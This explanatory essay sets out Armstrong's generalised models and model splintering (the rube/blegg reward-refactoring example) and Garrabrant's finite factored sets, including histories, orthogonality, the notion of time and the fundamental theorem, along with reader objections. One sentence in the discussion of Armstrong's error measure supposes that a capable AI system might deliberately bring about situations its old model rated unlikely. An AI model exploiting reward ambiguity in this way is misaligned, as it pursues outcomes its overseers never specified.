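To build *Q*ᵣ in the proof, we first assign all the probability of each old world to just one of its pairs. Every old world with positive probability has at least one pair, because otherwise the forward inequality would require its probability to be 0. The totals for the old worlds are now right, but some new worlds may have too much probability and others too little. We then move small amounts of probability along chains of pairs from a new world with too much to one with too little, keeping the old worlds' totals unchanged.

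A suitable chain always exists. Chains from the overfull world reach a set of new worlds, and a set of old worlds supplies their probability. By the forward inequality, the total probability of these old worlds is at most the total that the reachable worlds should have. So if one reachable world has too much, another must have too little. Some assignment of the probability has the smallest possible error, and since any positive error can be reduced, that smallest error is zero.

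There may be many ways to make the correction. Suppose one model has only colour, with red and blue equally likely, another has only metal, with palladium and vanadium equally likely, and the relation allows every pairing. Start by assigning palladium to both colours. Palladium now has probability 1 and vanadium 0, so we must move 1/2. We can take it all from the blue objects, all from the red ones, or 1/4 from each:

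| Probability taken from | Red, palladium | Red, vanadium | Blue, palladium | Blue, vanadium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue objects | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| both equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| red objects | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three rows have the right marginals, but someone who wants palladium and can see only colour should choose red objects in the first row and blue ones in the last. In the middle row, colour doesn't help. The two models and the morphism between them don't determine which row is correct.

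### Model splintering

Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when the features that a goal depends on break down in a new model. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that energy has a recognisable successor in relativity, whereas the old idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. He thinks honour has splintered into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and more, although people in honour cultures would probably have said it was a single thing.

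He works through an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory sorts *rubes*, which are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow, from *bleggs*, which are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow. Suppose a robot's model includes only colour and texture, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each red object. Its new model also includes shape and whether the object glows.

Armstrong calls the new model a *refinement* if a map *q* sends some or all of its worlds onto the full set of old worlds, and if its probabilities are at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A *refactoring* of the old reward *R* is a reward *R*\* on the new model that gives the same answer wherever the map applies, so *R*\*(*w*) = *R*(*q*(*w*)). There are infinitely many of them. For a single object, let "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" each be 1 if the object has the property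 and 0 if it doesn't. Then

*R*\* = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark

is a refactoring whenever the four weights add up to 1, because it gives every rube 1 and every blegg 0.

The robot then encounters a dark, furred, red egg, which Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* places between the rubes and the bleggs with a question mark. Its reward is α + δ, which is 1 if only redness counts, 0 if only shape counts, and 1/2 if all four properties count equally. The robot's past rewards fit all of these possibilities because the four properties had always varied together. The new reward is ambiguous because the properties did not combine freely in the old worlds. If the robot had already seen odd combinations and the reward for each, fewer refactorings would have fit its past rewards.

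Some refactorings agree with the past but are absurd, such as "count every red object except that one over there" when the exempted object is new. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural* refactorings, and the new model splinters the reward if there is no unique natural refactoring, up to some tolerated error. He requires a natural refactoring to be simple but doesn't fix a measure of simplicity or a size for the error, so the definition is least precise where it has to separate sensible extensions from absurd ones. He also suggests that splintering may be a matter of degree.

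Going through intermediate models can also hide the ambiguity. Suppose the robot trains on rubes and bleggs with a model that has only colour. If it first applies this model to a factory where colours and shapes mix freely, the obvious way to extend the reward is to count red objects, and adding shape afterwards doesn't change this. If it goes straight from the training examples to the model with both features, the reward could equally be for cubes. Armstrong recommends checking for splintering directly from the training examples, because a robot that takes the two-step route makes an arbitrary choice early on and doesn't revisit it.

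Armstrong hoped that an AI system could use splintering as a signal to ask people for guidance or to act more cautiously. But a system can go wrong without changing its model. For example, an image classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs might learn to classify by colour. It would then misjudge a white cat, even though the features and probabilities in its model had not changed. Armstrong's definitions can cover this case if the modeller at first counts only the training pictures as allowed worlds and treats the white cat as an addition. But then the modeller or the system has to recognise the addition.

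### What the category leaves out

Armstrong presented the formalism in May 2021 at a meeting of category theorists and AI safety researchers, which Hirsh describes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. According to Armstrong's slides, changes of environment fit the category well, but features are not well integrated into it and improvements to *Q* are not integrated at all, so transitions between models are "not so easy to understand". This was a serious admission, since transitions were the reason for the project.

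The treatment of features is flawed because the definition of a morphism does not involve them. As a result, nothing in the category distinguishes a description that breaks the world into parts from a list of names. Suppose we replace colour and texture in the bin example with a single feature, "Which world is this?", whose three values name the three allowed worlds. Matching each old world to its name is a morphism in both directions, so the two models are equivalent in the category.

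Armstrong defined one kind of morphism that uses features. It applies when the features divide into groups and the allowed worlds are all the combinations of one permitted option from each group. The relation then has to connect the groups one by one. This brings back free combination, though only between groups. The gas model's only such division is the trivial one, with all three features in a single group, because temperature depends on both pressure and volume.

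The problem with *Q* follows from the inequalities. If we keep the same worlds and pair each with itself, every set is stable, so the relation is a morphism only if the old and new probabilities are identical. Someone who learns that 70% of the objects are red, when the model predicted 50%, cannot express the correction as a morphism.

Learning from an observation does not fit either, although *Generalised models as a category* offers it as an example. Updating on "the object is red" keeps the red worlds, pairs each with itself and drops the rest. In the bin example, the world with a blue object had probability 0.5 before the update and is paired with nothing after it, so the forward inequality would require 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false.

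A refinement can add worlds that correspond to nothing in the old model, such as the world with the dark, furred, red egg. By the backward inequality, these worlds must have probability 0 if the connection is a morphism. They get a positive probability only when we improve *Q* afterwards. That improvement is what makes odd objects a concern, and it lies outside the category.

### Attempts at repair

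In July 2021 Armstrong loosened the definition of a morphism because it excluded his own standard example. The ideal gas law only approximates the behaviour of bouncing atoms, so no exact morphism connects the two models. *Generalised models* lists several weaker conditions, one of which requires only that every world with positive probability in either model be paired with at least one such world in the other. Armstrong concedes that observations still satisfy none of the conditions, and he gives them a separate definition that reverses the relation.

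He also measures how far a relation *r* is from being a morphism. *L*(*r*) is the smallest adjustment to both distributions that would make *r* a morphism, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all worlds. It is zero if *r* is already a morphism. For the correction from 50% to 70% red objects, *L* is |0.5 − 0.7| + |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.4.

Armstrong then extends the underlying model to this setting, provided the weaker condition holds. A number α between 0 and 1 determines how much of the error to attribute to the first model. If α = 0, the first model is correct and the underlying probability of red is 50%. If α = 1, the second model is correct and the probability is 70%. If α = 1/2, the probability is 60%.

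This partly accounts for improvements to *Q*, but *L* is a poor guide to splintering. Suppose the old model gives the odd egg probability 0, and the new one gives it one in a million, taken from the bleggs, with everything else unchanged. *L* is then two in a million, although the reward for that egg may still be anything from 0 to 1. Armstrong notes that a low value can mean either that two models make similar predictions or that the situations where they differ are unlikely. A capable AI system might bring about those situations on purpose, so their low probability under the old model would not be a good reason to ignore them.

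*L* also doesn't depend on the features, so Armstrong proposes a second measure based on *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain a variable is. This measure is the sum of the entropies of the separate features minus the entropy of the whole distribution. It is zero if the features are independent and grows as they constrain each other more. In the gas model, pressure and volume have 2 bits each, temperature about 3.08, and the whole distribution 4, so the result is about 3.08. Adding a copy of temperature under a new name doubles it to about 6.16, although the model can do nothing new. Armstrong suggests that the measure might indicate indirectly how hard it is to express an old model in new features. It is calculated separately from the morphisms, which still don't depend on the features.

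A category theorist who examined the construction in May 2022 thought the basic problem was the choice of morphisms. Inside each model, probabilities can express approximate connections between features, but a relation between models only allows or forbids a pairing. That is why the underlying model isn't unique. The weaker conditions didn't help much, because it is unclear what a relation of compatibility means between models that contradict each other. In the theorist's view, the right class of morphisms had certainly not been found yet. If it were found, researchers might be able to use category theory to prove that certain ways of updating a model are safe, or that others must sometimes fail.

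The examination proposed using the joint distribution as the morphism, so a morphism between the colour and metal models would include one row of the table above. This removes the ambiguity, at least when the marginals exist, but partial distributions may not have them. Chaining these morphisms would need another rule, because a joint distribution for colour and metal and another for metal and shape don't determine one for colour and shape. The proposal also wouldn't allow corrections to *Q*, because the marginals would still have to match *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ exactly.

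No later work seems to have completed the repair. A more technical sequel to the 2022 examination was planned but does not appear to have followed, and Armstrong's sequence *Generalised models* contains five posts, the last from July 2021. By the time of his 2022 interview with AXRP, he had moved to a company, Aligned AI, and was unsure whether the formalism was useful "except as a thinking tool". He said that it could represent almost any change of model, but that such universality is easy to achieve in mathematics, and that it was just as easy to construct cases where extending a concept works as cases where it fails.

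Armstrong turned to experiments with image classifiers. In one task, the system trains on smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with "sad". It then sees pictures where the face and word disagree, and has to produce several candidates for what its reward was based on. A simpler task uses pictures of one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would sort the training pictures equally well. Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures could settle which features mattered. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful features are the two digits, but if they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the halves are more useful.

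## Finite factored sets: history and time

Unlike Armstrong, who lets a modeller rule out any combination of feature values, Garrabrant requires every combination to be possible. This lets him work out exactly which features a variable depends on. From these dependencies he derives an order on variables, which he calls time. The definitions do not use probabilities, a directed graph or measurements of time.

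### Factorisations and partitions

Garrabrant words his definition of a factorisation to mirror the definition of a partition. Let *S* be a finite set, whose elements are the states. Both definitions use a *bijection*, a function that pairs off the elements of two sets with none left over:

- A *partition* of *S* is a set *X* of nonempty subsets of *S* such that the function from the disjoint union of *X* to *S* is a bijection.
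- A *factorisation* of *S* is a set *B* of nontrivial partitions of *S* such that the function from *S* to the Cartesian product of *B* is a bijection.

The disjoint union contains a pair for every part and every element of that part, and the function sends each pair to its element. Two pairs would go to the same element if parts overlapped, and no pair would go to an element that was in none of the parts. So the function is a bijection exactly when the parts cover *S* without overlapping.

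In the definition of a factorisation, a nontrivial partition has more than one part. The function is the reading map, so the definition requires both determination and free combination.

The definition of a factorisation is the definition of a partition with subsets replaced by partitions, "nonempty" by "nontrivial" and the disjoint union by the product, and with the function reversed. A partition breaks the size of *S* into a sum, and a factorisation breaks it into a product. Four states can form parts of sizes 3 and 1, but if they have two factors, each factor must have two values, because 2 × 2 is the only way to write 4 as a product of two numbers larger than 1.

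The two-bit strings have four factorisations:

| Factors | Arrangement of the strings |
|---|---|
| Which string is it? | 00, 01, 10, 11 in a single row |
| First bit, second bit | 00, 01 above 10, 11 |
| First bit, equality | 00, 01 above 11, 10 |
| Second bit, equality | 00, 10 above 11, 01 |

In the last three arrangements, the rows are the parts of one factor and the columns are the parts of the other. No further factorisations exist. All parts of a factor must have the same size, because each part contains exactly one string for each combination of the other factors' values, so a factor with two parts splits the four strings into two pairs. There are only three ways to do that, and each choice of two gives one of these three grids.

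We can count the factorisations of larger sets by counting grids. We can arrange six states in a grid of two rows and three columns in 6! = 720 ways. Reordering the rows or the columns doesn't change the partitions, so we divide by 2! × 3! = 12 and get 60. Adding the single factor "Which state is it?" gives 61 factorisations. Eight states have 840 factorisations with two values for one factor and four for the other, and 840 with three yes/no factors. Adding the single factor gives 1,681. A set with a prime number of states has only the single factor.

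| Number of states | Number of factorisations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 61 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 1,681 |
| 9 | 5,041 |
| 10 | 15,121 |
| 12 | 13,638,241 |

For 24 states, the count exceeds 4 × 10²¹. Garrabrant, who trained as a combinatorialist, was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these numbers. He added one in April 2021. In MIRI's talk, he compares them to the Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set and are among the encyclopedia's earliest entries.

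The set of two-bit strings gives no reason to choose the two bits as features, and larger sets offer far more alternatives. For example, using the three bits is one of 840 ways to describe the eight three-bit strings with three yes/no factors.

### Mixing two states

We can combine two states into a new one by taking some factors' values from each. For a set *C* of factors and two states *s* and *t*, let χ(*C*; *s*, *t*) be the state that has *s*'s values for the factors in *C* and *t*'s values for all the others. Garrabrant calls χ the *chimera function*, after the mythical monster with parts from several animals.

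The result depends on the factorisation. Let *C* contain only the first bit, and mix *s* = 00 with *t* = 10. If the other factor is the second bit, the new state takes the first bit 0 from *s* and the second bit 0 from *t*, so it is 00. If the other factor is whether the bits are equal, the new state takes the first bit 0 from *s* and "not equal" from *t*, so it is 01. The instruction "change the first bit of 10 to 0 and leave everything else alone" is therefore ambiguous unless the other factor is specified.

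Garrabrant proves that mixing also characterises factorisations. A set of nontrivial partitions is a factorisation exactly when, whichever state we choose to supply each partition's value, exactly one state has all the chosen values. Free combination guarantees at least one such state, and determination guarantees at most one. The questions "Is it red?" and "Is it green?" don't form a factorisation, because we could take a yes to the first from a red point and a yes to the second from a green point, and no point has both answers.

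### The history of a variable

A set *C* of factors *generates* a variable *X* if the values of the factors in *C* determine the value of *X*. Equivalently, *X* has the same value in χ(*C*; *s*, *t*) as in *s* for all states *s* and *t*. Changing the values of the factors outside *C* to their values in another state therefore leaves *X* unchanged.

These two descriptions are equivalent. If the factors in *C* determine *X*, then *X* has the same value in *s* and in the mixed state, because those states agree on *C*. Conversely, suppose mixing never changes *X*, and take two states *s* and *t* that agree on *C*. Mixing them gives *t*, so *X* has the same value in *t* as in *s*.

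When the factors are the two bits, they together generate the question "Are the bits equal?", but neither does so alone. For example, changing the second bit of 00 gives 01, which changes the answer even though the first bit stays the same.

A generating set for *X* can include unnecessary factors, and the full set of factors generates every variable. Garrabrant defines the *history* of *X*, written *h*(*X*), as the smallest generating set. "Smallest" means that every other generating set contains it, a stronger requirement than having the fewest factors. If {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} both generated a variable and no smaller set did, both would have the fewest factors, but the variable would have no history.

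This never happens in a finite factored set, because the overlap of two sets that generate a variable also generates it. Suppose the factors are *a*, *b* and *c*, and that {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} both generate *X*. Let *s* and *t* be any two different states.

1. Replace *s*'s value of *a* with *t*'s. This leaves *b* and *c* unchanged, and they settle *X*, so *X* keeps its value.
2. In the resulting state, replace the value of *c* with *t*'s. This leaves *a* and *b* unchanged, and they also settle *X*, so *X* again keeps its value.

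Only *b* now comes from *s*. Since *t* could have been any state, *b* alone settles *X*. For any two generating sets *C* and *D*, the same two replacements give

χ(*C* ∩ *D*; *s*, *t*) = χ(*C*; χ(*D*; *s*, *t*), *t*).

On the right, the inner mix has the same value of *X* as *s* because *D* generates *X*, and the outer mix preserves that value because *C* generates *X*. So *C* ∩ *D* generates *X*. There are finitely many generating sets, so we can intersect all of them, two at a time, to get the history.

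The proof needs free combination because the state produced by the first replacement, which has *t*'s value of *a* and *s*'s values of *b* and *c*, has to exist. Suppose only 00 and 11 are possible, and *X* is "Is it 00?" The first bit alone settles *X*, and so does the second, but the two one-bit sets have an empty intersection, which settles only constants. The proof fails when it changes the first bit of 00 and keeps the second, because 10 is not possible. There is also no good way to say which of the two bits *X* depends on.

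Armstrong's gas model has the same problem. Temperature is pressure times volume, so volume and temperature together determine pressure, and pressure also determines itself. These two generating sets have no feature in common, so pressure has no history. The equation doesn't specify which quantities depend on which, so a model like this has to specify that in some other way.

The argument uses determination to ensure that *X* has at least one generating set. Without it, all the features together could leave the value of *X* open.

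The set of factors also has to be finite. In his interview with AXRP, Garrabrant considers infinite strings of ones and zeros, with one factor for each bit, and asks whether a string contains finitely many ones. We can ignore any finite number of bits at the start, and the remaining bits still generate the answer. Since any bit can be left out this way, no bit belongs to every generating set, and the overlap of all of them is empty. The overlap of two generating sets still generates the variable, as in the proof, but the overlap of infinitely many need not.

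It follows from the definition that a constant has an empty history, that a factor's history contains only that factor (if there are any states), and that the history of two variables taken together is the union of their histories.

### Orthogonality and order

Garrabrant calls two variables *orthogonal* if their histories share no factor. He says that *X* is *before* *Y* if *h*(*X*) is contained in *h*(*Y*), and *strictly before* *Y* if *h*(*Y*) also has a factor that *h*(*X*) lacks. Two different variables with the same history are each before the other, but neither is strictly before the other.

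For the two-bit strings, the order depends on the factorisation:

| Factors | History of first bit | History of second bit | History of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit, second bit | first bit | second bit | first bit, second bit |
| First bit, equality | first bit | first bit, equality | equality |
| Which string is it? | string | string | string |

If the factors are the two bits, both are strictly before equality, as when two people each write down a bit and a third compares them. If the factors are the first bit and equality, both are strictly before the second bit, as when one person writes a bit and another, who has already decided whether to copy or flip it, writes the second. The same four outcomes are possible in both cases. If the only factor is the string itself, all three variables have the same history, so none is strictly before another.

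If two variables are orthogonal and there is at least one state, every value of one can occur with every value of the other. Garrabrant says he originally worked with this weaker condition, which does not guarantee orthogonality. The first bit and equality meet it under any factorisation. But when the factors are the two bits, equality also depends on the first bit, because changing that bit while holding the second fixed changes equality. The two variables are then not orthogonal, since orthogonal variables have no factor that affects both.

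Orthogonality is also stricter than independence under a single probability distribution. When two fair coins are flipped independently, each result is independent of whether the coins match, even though the two results together determine it. This can't happen with orthogonality. If *X* and *Y* are each orthogonal to *Z*, neither of their histories shares a factor with *h*(*Z*), so the union of their histories doesn't either, and *X* and *Y* together are orthogonal to *Z*. Garrabrant also defines conditional orthogonality, which he needs to infer temporal order from data.

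He shows that the order itself can be defined from orthogonality alone:

*X* is before *Y* exactly when every variable orthogonal to *Y* is also orthogonal to *X*.

If *h*(*X*) is contained in *h*(*Y*), then any history disjoint from *h*(*Y*) is also disjoint from *h*(*X*), which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose *X* is not before *Y*. Then *h*(*X*) contains some factor *b* that is not in *h*(*Y*). The history of *b* is {*b*}, so *b* is orthogonal to *Y* but not to *X*.

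Anyone with a complete list of which variables are orthogonal to which could reconstruct the time order without knowing the factors. In the comparison story, only constants are orthogonal to equality. Constants are orthogonal to everything, including both bits, so both bits are before equality. The second bit is orthogonal to the first but not to itself, so it is not before the first. Garrabrant considers this reading of time natural and thinks it would still hold even if something else replaced factored sets.

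### The case for calling it time

MIRI introduces the work as "a new way of thinking about time". Garrabrant's main illustration is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. He takes *S* to be the set of all possible runs. The game is deterministic, so the starting board fixes the run, and the factors are the starting states of the cells.

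A board of five by five cells has 25 factors and 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 runs. To avoid making up rules for the edge, we consider only later cells that the starting board determines, which leaves nine cells after one step and one after two. After one step, the central cell's history is the nine central starting cells, and after two steps it is the whole board. The cell's condition after one step is therefore strictly before its condition after two.

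The top-left and bottom-right of the nine cells after one step have overlapping histories, because both depend on the central cell's starting condition. Neither history contains the other, so neither comes before the other. The top-left one is orthogonal to the starting condition of the board's bottom-right corner, which is too far away to affect it in one step.

Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones. An event's past light cone is the region of space and time from which light or anything slower could have reached it. If one event is in another's past, its past light cone lies inside the other's. In relativity too, some pairs of events have no definite order, so the fact that some histories can't be compared isn't by itself a reason to reject the name "time".

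Later events in a process usually depend on earlier ones, so the events don't each become a factor. Suppose a computer's condition tomorrow depends partly on its condition today. We can make today's condition one factor and put everything else that affects tomorrow's condition into a second, with three values: the computer works tomorrow whatever happens today, it fails tomorrow whatever happens today, or its condition stays the same. Tomorrow's condition has both factors in its history and today's has only the first, so today's condition is strictly before tomorrow's. Neither today's condition nor the second factor is before the other, although we might naturally think of the second factor as tomorrow's luck.

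In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant describes factors as initial or primitive, because only constants are strictly before them. The host, Daniel Filan, prefers "primitive". That word fits the second factor better, because that factor need not be present at the start of anything.

If *X* is coarser than *Y*, any factors that determine *Y* also determine *X*, so *X* can never be strictly later than *Y*. For example, "Was Monday above freezing?" is no later than "What was Monday's temperature?" If each day's temperature is a separate factor, a weekly average usually has the same history as the full record of seven temperatures, so the two are at the same point in the order. Both are strictly later than Monday's temperature alone.

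Garrabrant wants this result because he thinks of an agent as gathering information, so that being later means being more informed. The result also helps with loops in which an agent's forecast affects the event it forecasts. If the forecast is a coarse version of the event, it cannot come later than the event, even though its content seems to come from the future. This doesn't apply directly to a forecast that can be wrong, because such a forecast is not a function of the event.

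He also compares history to entropy. Entropy measures how much randomness goes into a variable, while history records which randomness does. Physicists often use entropy to give time a direction, usually by starting from an unlikely state and explaining why entropy then increases. The analogy leaves out this main feature of entropy, because nothing in a factored set makes one state more likely than another.

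### Where the order departs from clock time

The time order in a factored set doesn't measure durations. In the Game of Life example, the whole starting board, the nine cells after one step and the central cell after two steps all have the same history, so none is strictly before the others, even though they occur at different steps of the game. Garrabrant accepts this and says that the order matches the game's time only for parts of the board, such as individual cells.

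The choice of factors can even reverse the order. Garrabrant mentions a system with two cells, *X* and *Y*. At each step *X* stays the same, and *Y* changes to 1 if the cells differ and to 0 if they are equal. This is the two-bit example again, with equality as the next value of *Y*:

| Factors | History of *Y* at the start | History of *Y* after one step |
|---|---|---|
| *X*, *Y* at the start | *Y* at the start | *X*, *Y* at the start |
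| *X*, *Y* after one step | *X*, *Y* after one step | *Y* after one step |

*Y* at the start is strictly before *Y* after one step if the starting cells are the factors, and strictly after it if the cells after one step are the factors. Both factorisations are valid because the system is reversible, so either pair of cells determines the whole run. Garrabrant responds that the probabilities can single out the starting cells if those are independent and the later ones are not, but the set of runs alone can't. When a reader suggested that another factorisation of the Game of Life might put a later step before an earlier one, Garrabrant agreed that there are very many factorisations and that they all define "before" differently.

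In a comment on MIRI's sequence of posts, Chris van Merwijk raised another oddity, which arises when a physical law works equally well in both directions of time. Suppose a field develops under such a law, and the factors are its values everywhere at time 0. Its value at a given place at time 2 depends on a wider region than its value there at time 1, so time 2 counts as later. By the same reasoning, time −2 is later than both time −1 and time 1. The order depends on distance from time 0, and both directions count as the future. Van Merwijk noted that this captures the symmetry of the law, but he wasn't sure what to make of comparisons between times on opposite sides of time 0.

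He also considers a computer that calculates a function. Suppose the input is a ten-digit number, each digit is a factor, and the output is the last digit. The output's history is just that digit, so the output is strictly before the input, although the computer produces it afterwards. This result assumes that the computer works correctly in every possible world. If it can also malfunction, and this is a further factor, the output depends on that factor but the input doesn't, so the output is no longer before the input. Van Merwijk is inclined to think that a good theory should behave this way.

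### Alice, Bob and the envelopes

A reader who posts as cousin_it pressed a similar objection in the discussion of MIRI's talk. Numbers are hidden in ten envelopes, and Alice and Bob learn some of them in one of three ways:

1. Alice looks in three envelopes, and Bob separately looks in all ten.
2. Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw, and he then looks in the other seven.
3. Bob looks in all ten envelopes and tells Alice the contents of three.

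Suppose the factors are the contents of the ten envelopes. The history of Alice's knowledge then contains three factors, and the history of Bob's contains all ten. Her knowledge is always strictly before his, even if he knew everything first and told her. The reader concluded that "before" means something closer to "depends on fewer basic facts."

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that it was not quite right to call the relation causal, but he defended the definition. He thought the contents of three envelopes do seem upstream of the contents of ten. If Alice could misread an envelope, what she saw would no longer be the same variable as what was inside, so it would not automatically be before what Bob saw. If she cannot misread one in any possible world, nobody can change what she saw without changing the envelopes.

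We can test this defence by adding a factor for Alice's mistakes, whether in reading or in hearing, and assuming that Bob makes none:

| Case | Alice's history | Bob's history | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both look separately | three envelopes, mistakes | ten envelopes | none |
| Alice tells Bob | three envelopes, mistakes | ten envelopes, mistakes | Alice strictly before Bob |
| Bob tells Alice | three envelopes, mistakes | ten envelopes | none |

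The order stays the same in the second case because Bob's knowledge now includes any mistakes in Alice's report. In the third, Bob's knowledge as a whole is not before Alice's, since she never learns about the other seven envelopes. But what he saw in the three envelopes he told her about has only those envelopes in its history, and it is strictly before what she heard. So the order matches the direction of the message once the model allows for error and we compare the right variables. The objection still applies to any model that treats Alice's perception as perfect, and Garrabrant wants his framework to handle variables that determine one another.

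The same reader gave a case in which Alice seems to move earlier in time by forgetting a number. She looks in three envelopes and tells Bob the numbers inside, and he looks in seven more. She also looks in a special envelope but doesn't tell him what it contains. Her knowledge is not before Bob's, because hers depends on the special envelope and his doesn't. If she later forgets that number, only the three shared envelopes remain in her history, and her knowledge is now strictly before his, although the message between them is the same.

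Garrabrant replied that what Alice knows before forgetting and what she knows afterwards are two variables, with different information and therefore different places in the order. In his view, a variable is only its information. If two instruments show the same reading in every state, they are the same partition, and there is no fact about which came first. He calls this *variable non-realism* and considers it his largest disagreement with Pearl, whose graphs can contain a variable and a copy of it as separate nodes with different arrows.

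He conceded that the order can disagree with physical time when we look only at what people know about the envelopes. When cousin_it complained that reading "strictly before" as causality was confusing, he partly agreed and said this was part of why he speaks of time instead. "Time" is a puzzling choice, since the envelope cases conflict with clock time at least as much as with causation. "Dependence" would fit the definition without suggesting a clock, but it would lose the analogy with light cones.

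When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that *X* is before *Y*, Garrabrant replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He suggested that a reasoner would be more likely to know *X* without *Y* than *Y* without *X*, because learning *Y* usually means learning enough to work out *X*. This is a guess about how people and algorithms learn, and it can fail. If Bob is told only that two bits are equal, he knows whether the bits are equal without knowing the value of either one, even though both bits are before their equality.

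His other suggestions were more secure. If the variables also belong to a causal graph that fits the probabilities and has no deterministic relations or accidental independences, there should be a path from *X* to *Y*. And if *Z* is orthogonal to *Y*, and so gives no information about *Y*, it gives no information about *X* either. Combining many such variables would still give no information about *X*.

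## Inferring time from probabilities

So far someone has supplied the factors, and the order of the variables followed from them. A scientist usually starts without factors and has only a record of how often each world occurs. Pearl's methods also need someone to choose the variables first, which Garrabrant calls "cheating" in the slides for MIRI's talk.

His own method starts with a set of worlds and their probabilities, and treats every partition of the worlds as a variable. Independences in the probabilities are evidence about which variables are orthogonal, and facts about orthogonality restrict the time order. Many useful independences are conditional, so he first needs a conditional version of orthogonality.

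### Histories under a condition

Learning a fact leaves us with a smaller set *E* of possible states. We might try to define the history of *X* given *E* as the smallest set of factors that settles *X* within *E*. This fails when only 00 and 11 remain, because either bit then settles the first bit and there is no smallest set. Garrabrant therefore adds a condition about mixing. A set *C* of factors generates *X* given *E* if:

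- any two states in *E* that agree on *C* also agree on *X*, and
- for any two states *s* and *t* in *E*, the mixed state χ(*C*; *s*, *t*) is also in *E*.

The mixing condition means that learning *E* creates no link between the factors in *C* and the others, so any values that the factors in *C* take in *E* can be combined with any values that the other factors take in *E*, and the resulting state is still in *E*. The *conditional history* *h*(*X* | *E*) is the smallest set that meets both conditions. It always exists in a finite factored set because the mixing condition keeps the state in *E* after each replacement, so the earlier proof by two replacements still works.

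Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who summarised the work in his Alignment Newsletter, gives examples in which the factors are three bits:

| What we know | Possible states | History of the first bit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all eight | first bit |
| the first two bits are equal | 000, 001, 110, 111 | first and second bits |
| all three bits are equal | 000, 111 | all three bits |

In the middle row, we can't change only the first bit of 000, because 100 is not in *E*. We can change the third bit freely, so it is not in the history. A condition can also shrink a history. If we know that the first bit is 0, its history is empty because its value is already fixed.

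Adding factors to a generating set always gives another generating set when there is no condition, but it may not when there is one. For example, given that the first two bits are equal, the third bit generates itself, but the first and third bits together do not generate the third bit. Taking the first and third bits from 000 and the second bit from 110 gives 010, which is not in *E* because its first two bits differ.

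Two variables are *conditionally orthogonal* given *E* if their histories given *E* share no factor. They are orthogonal given a variable *Z* if they are orthogonal given each value of *Z*. In Shah's example, the first two bits are orthogonal until we know whether they are equal. A variable *X* is orthogonal to itself given *Z* exactly when *Z* determines *X*.

### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant's main theorem connects this definition with probability. It concerns only distributions that make the factors independent, so that the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. We can call them *product distributions*. By the theorem, *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* exactly when every product distribution *P* satisfies

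*P*(*x*, *z*) × *P*(*y*, *z*) = *P*(*x*, *y*, *z*) × *P*(*z*)

for all values *x*, *y* and *z*. This is conditional independence, written so that it also makes sense when *P*(*z*) is zero.

It is fairly easy to get from orthogonality to independence. Fix a value *z*, and let *C* be the history of *X* given *z*. By the mixing condition, *z* amounts to one requirement on the factors in *C* and a separate one on the rest. Let *p* be the probability that the factors in *C* meet their requirement, and *p*ₓ the probability that they meet it and also give *X* the value *x*. Let *q* and *q*ᵧ be the corresponding probabilities for the other factors and *Y*. Then

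*P*(*z*) = *pq*, *P*(*x*, *z*) = *p*ₓ*q*, *P*(*y*, *z*) = *pq*ᵧ, *P*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *p*ₓ*q*ᵧ,

and both sides of the theorem's equation equal *pp*ₓ*qq*ᵧ.

The converse takes more work, and Garrabrant proves it with polynomials. Suppose the factors are two bits. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the probabilities that the first bit is 0 or 1, and let *b*₀ and *b*₁ be the same for the second bit. The probability of any event is then a polynomial with one term for each state:

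| Event | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| any state | (*a*₀ + *a*₁)(*b*₀ + *b*₁) |
| first bit is 0 | *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) |
| bits are equal | *a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₁*b*₁ |
| first bit is 0 and bits are equal | *a*₀*b*₀ |

If the first bit and equality are independent, the top polynomial times the bottom one must equal the product of the two in between. The difference works out as

*a*₀*a*₁(*b*₀ + *b*₁)(*b*₀ − *b*₁).

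This is zero exactly when the second bit is fair or the first never varies. The two variables are independent under some product distributions but not others, so they are not orthogonal.

For the general proof, suppose that *X* and *Y* are independent given *z* under every product distribution. The two sides are then equal for all positive values of the letters, since we can rescale any positive values into probabilities. Polynomials that are equal for all positive values are identical, so the two sides are the same polynomial.

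Polynomials split into primes much as whole numbers do. Garrabrant shows that the polynomial for *z* has one prime for each group of factors that *z* links together. With no condition, each bit has its own prime, *a*₀ + *a*₁ and *b*₀ + *b*₁. If we know the bits are equal, there is only one prime, *a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₁*b*₁, because the condition links them.

Now suppose the histories of *X* and *Y* given *z* share a factor, and take the prime for that factor's group.

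1. The prime divides the polynomial for *z*, so it divides the product of the polynomials for (*x*, *z*) and (*y*, *z*), whichever *x* and *y* we choose.
2. A prime that divides a product divides one of the terms. So it must divide the polynomial for (*x*, *z*) for every *x*, or the one for (*y*, *z*) for every *y*. Otherwise we could choose an *x* and a *y* for which it divided neither.
3. If it does so for every *x*, then learning *X* puts no further restriction on that group of factors. The group therefore has no effect on *X* given *z* and can't contain a factor from its history. The same argument applies to *Y*. Either way, this contradicts the assumption that the histories share the factor.

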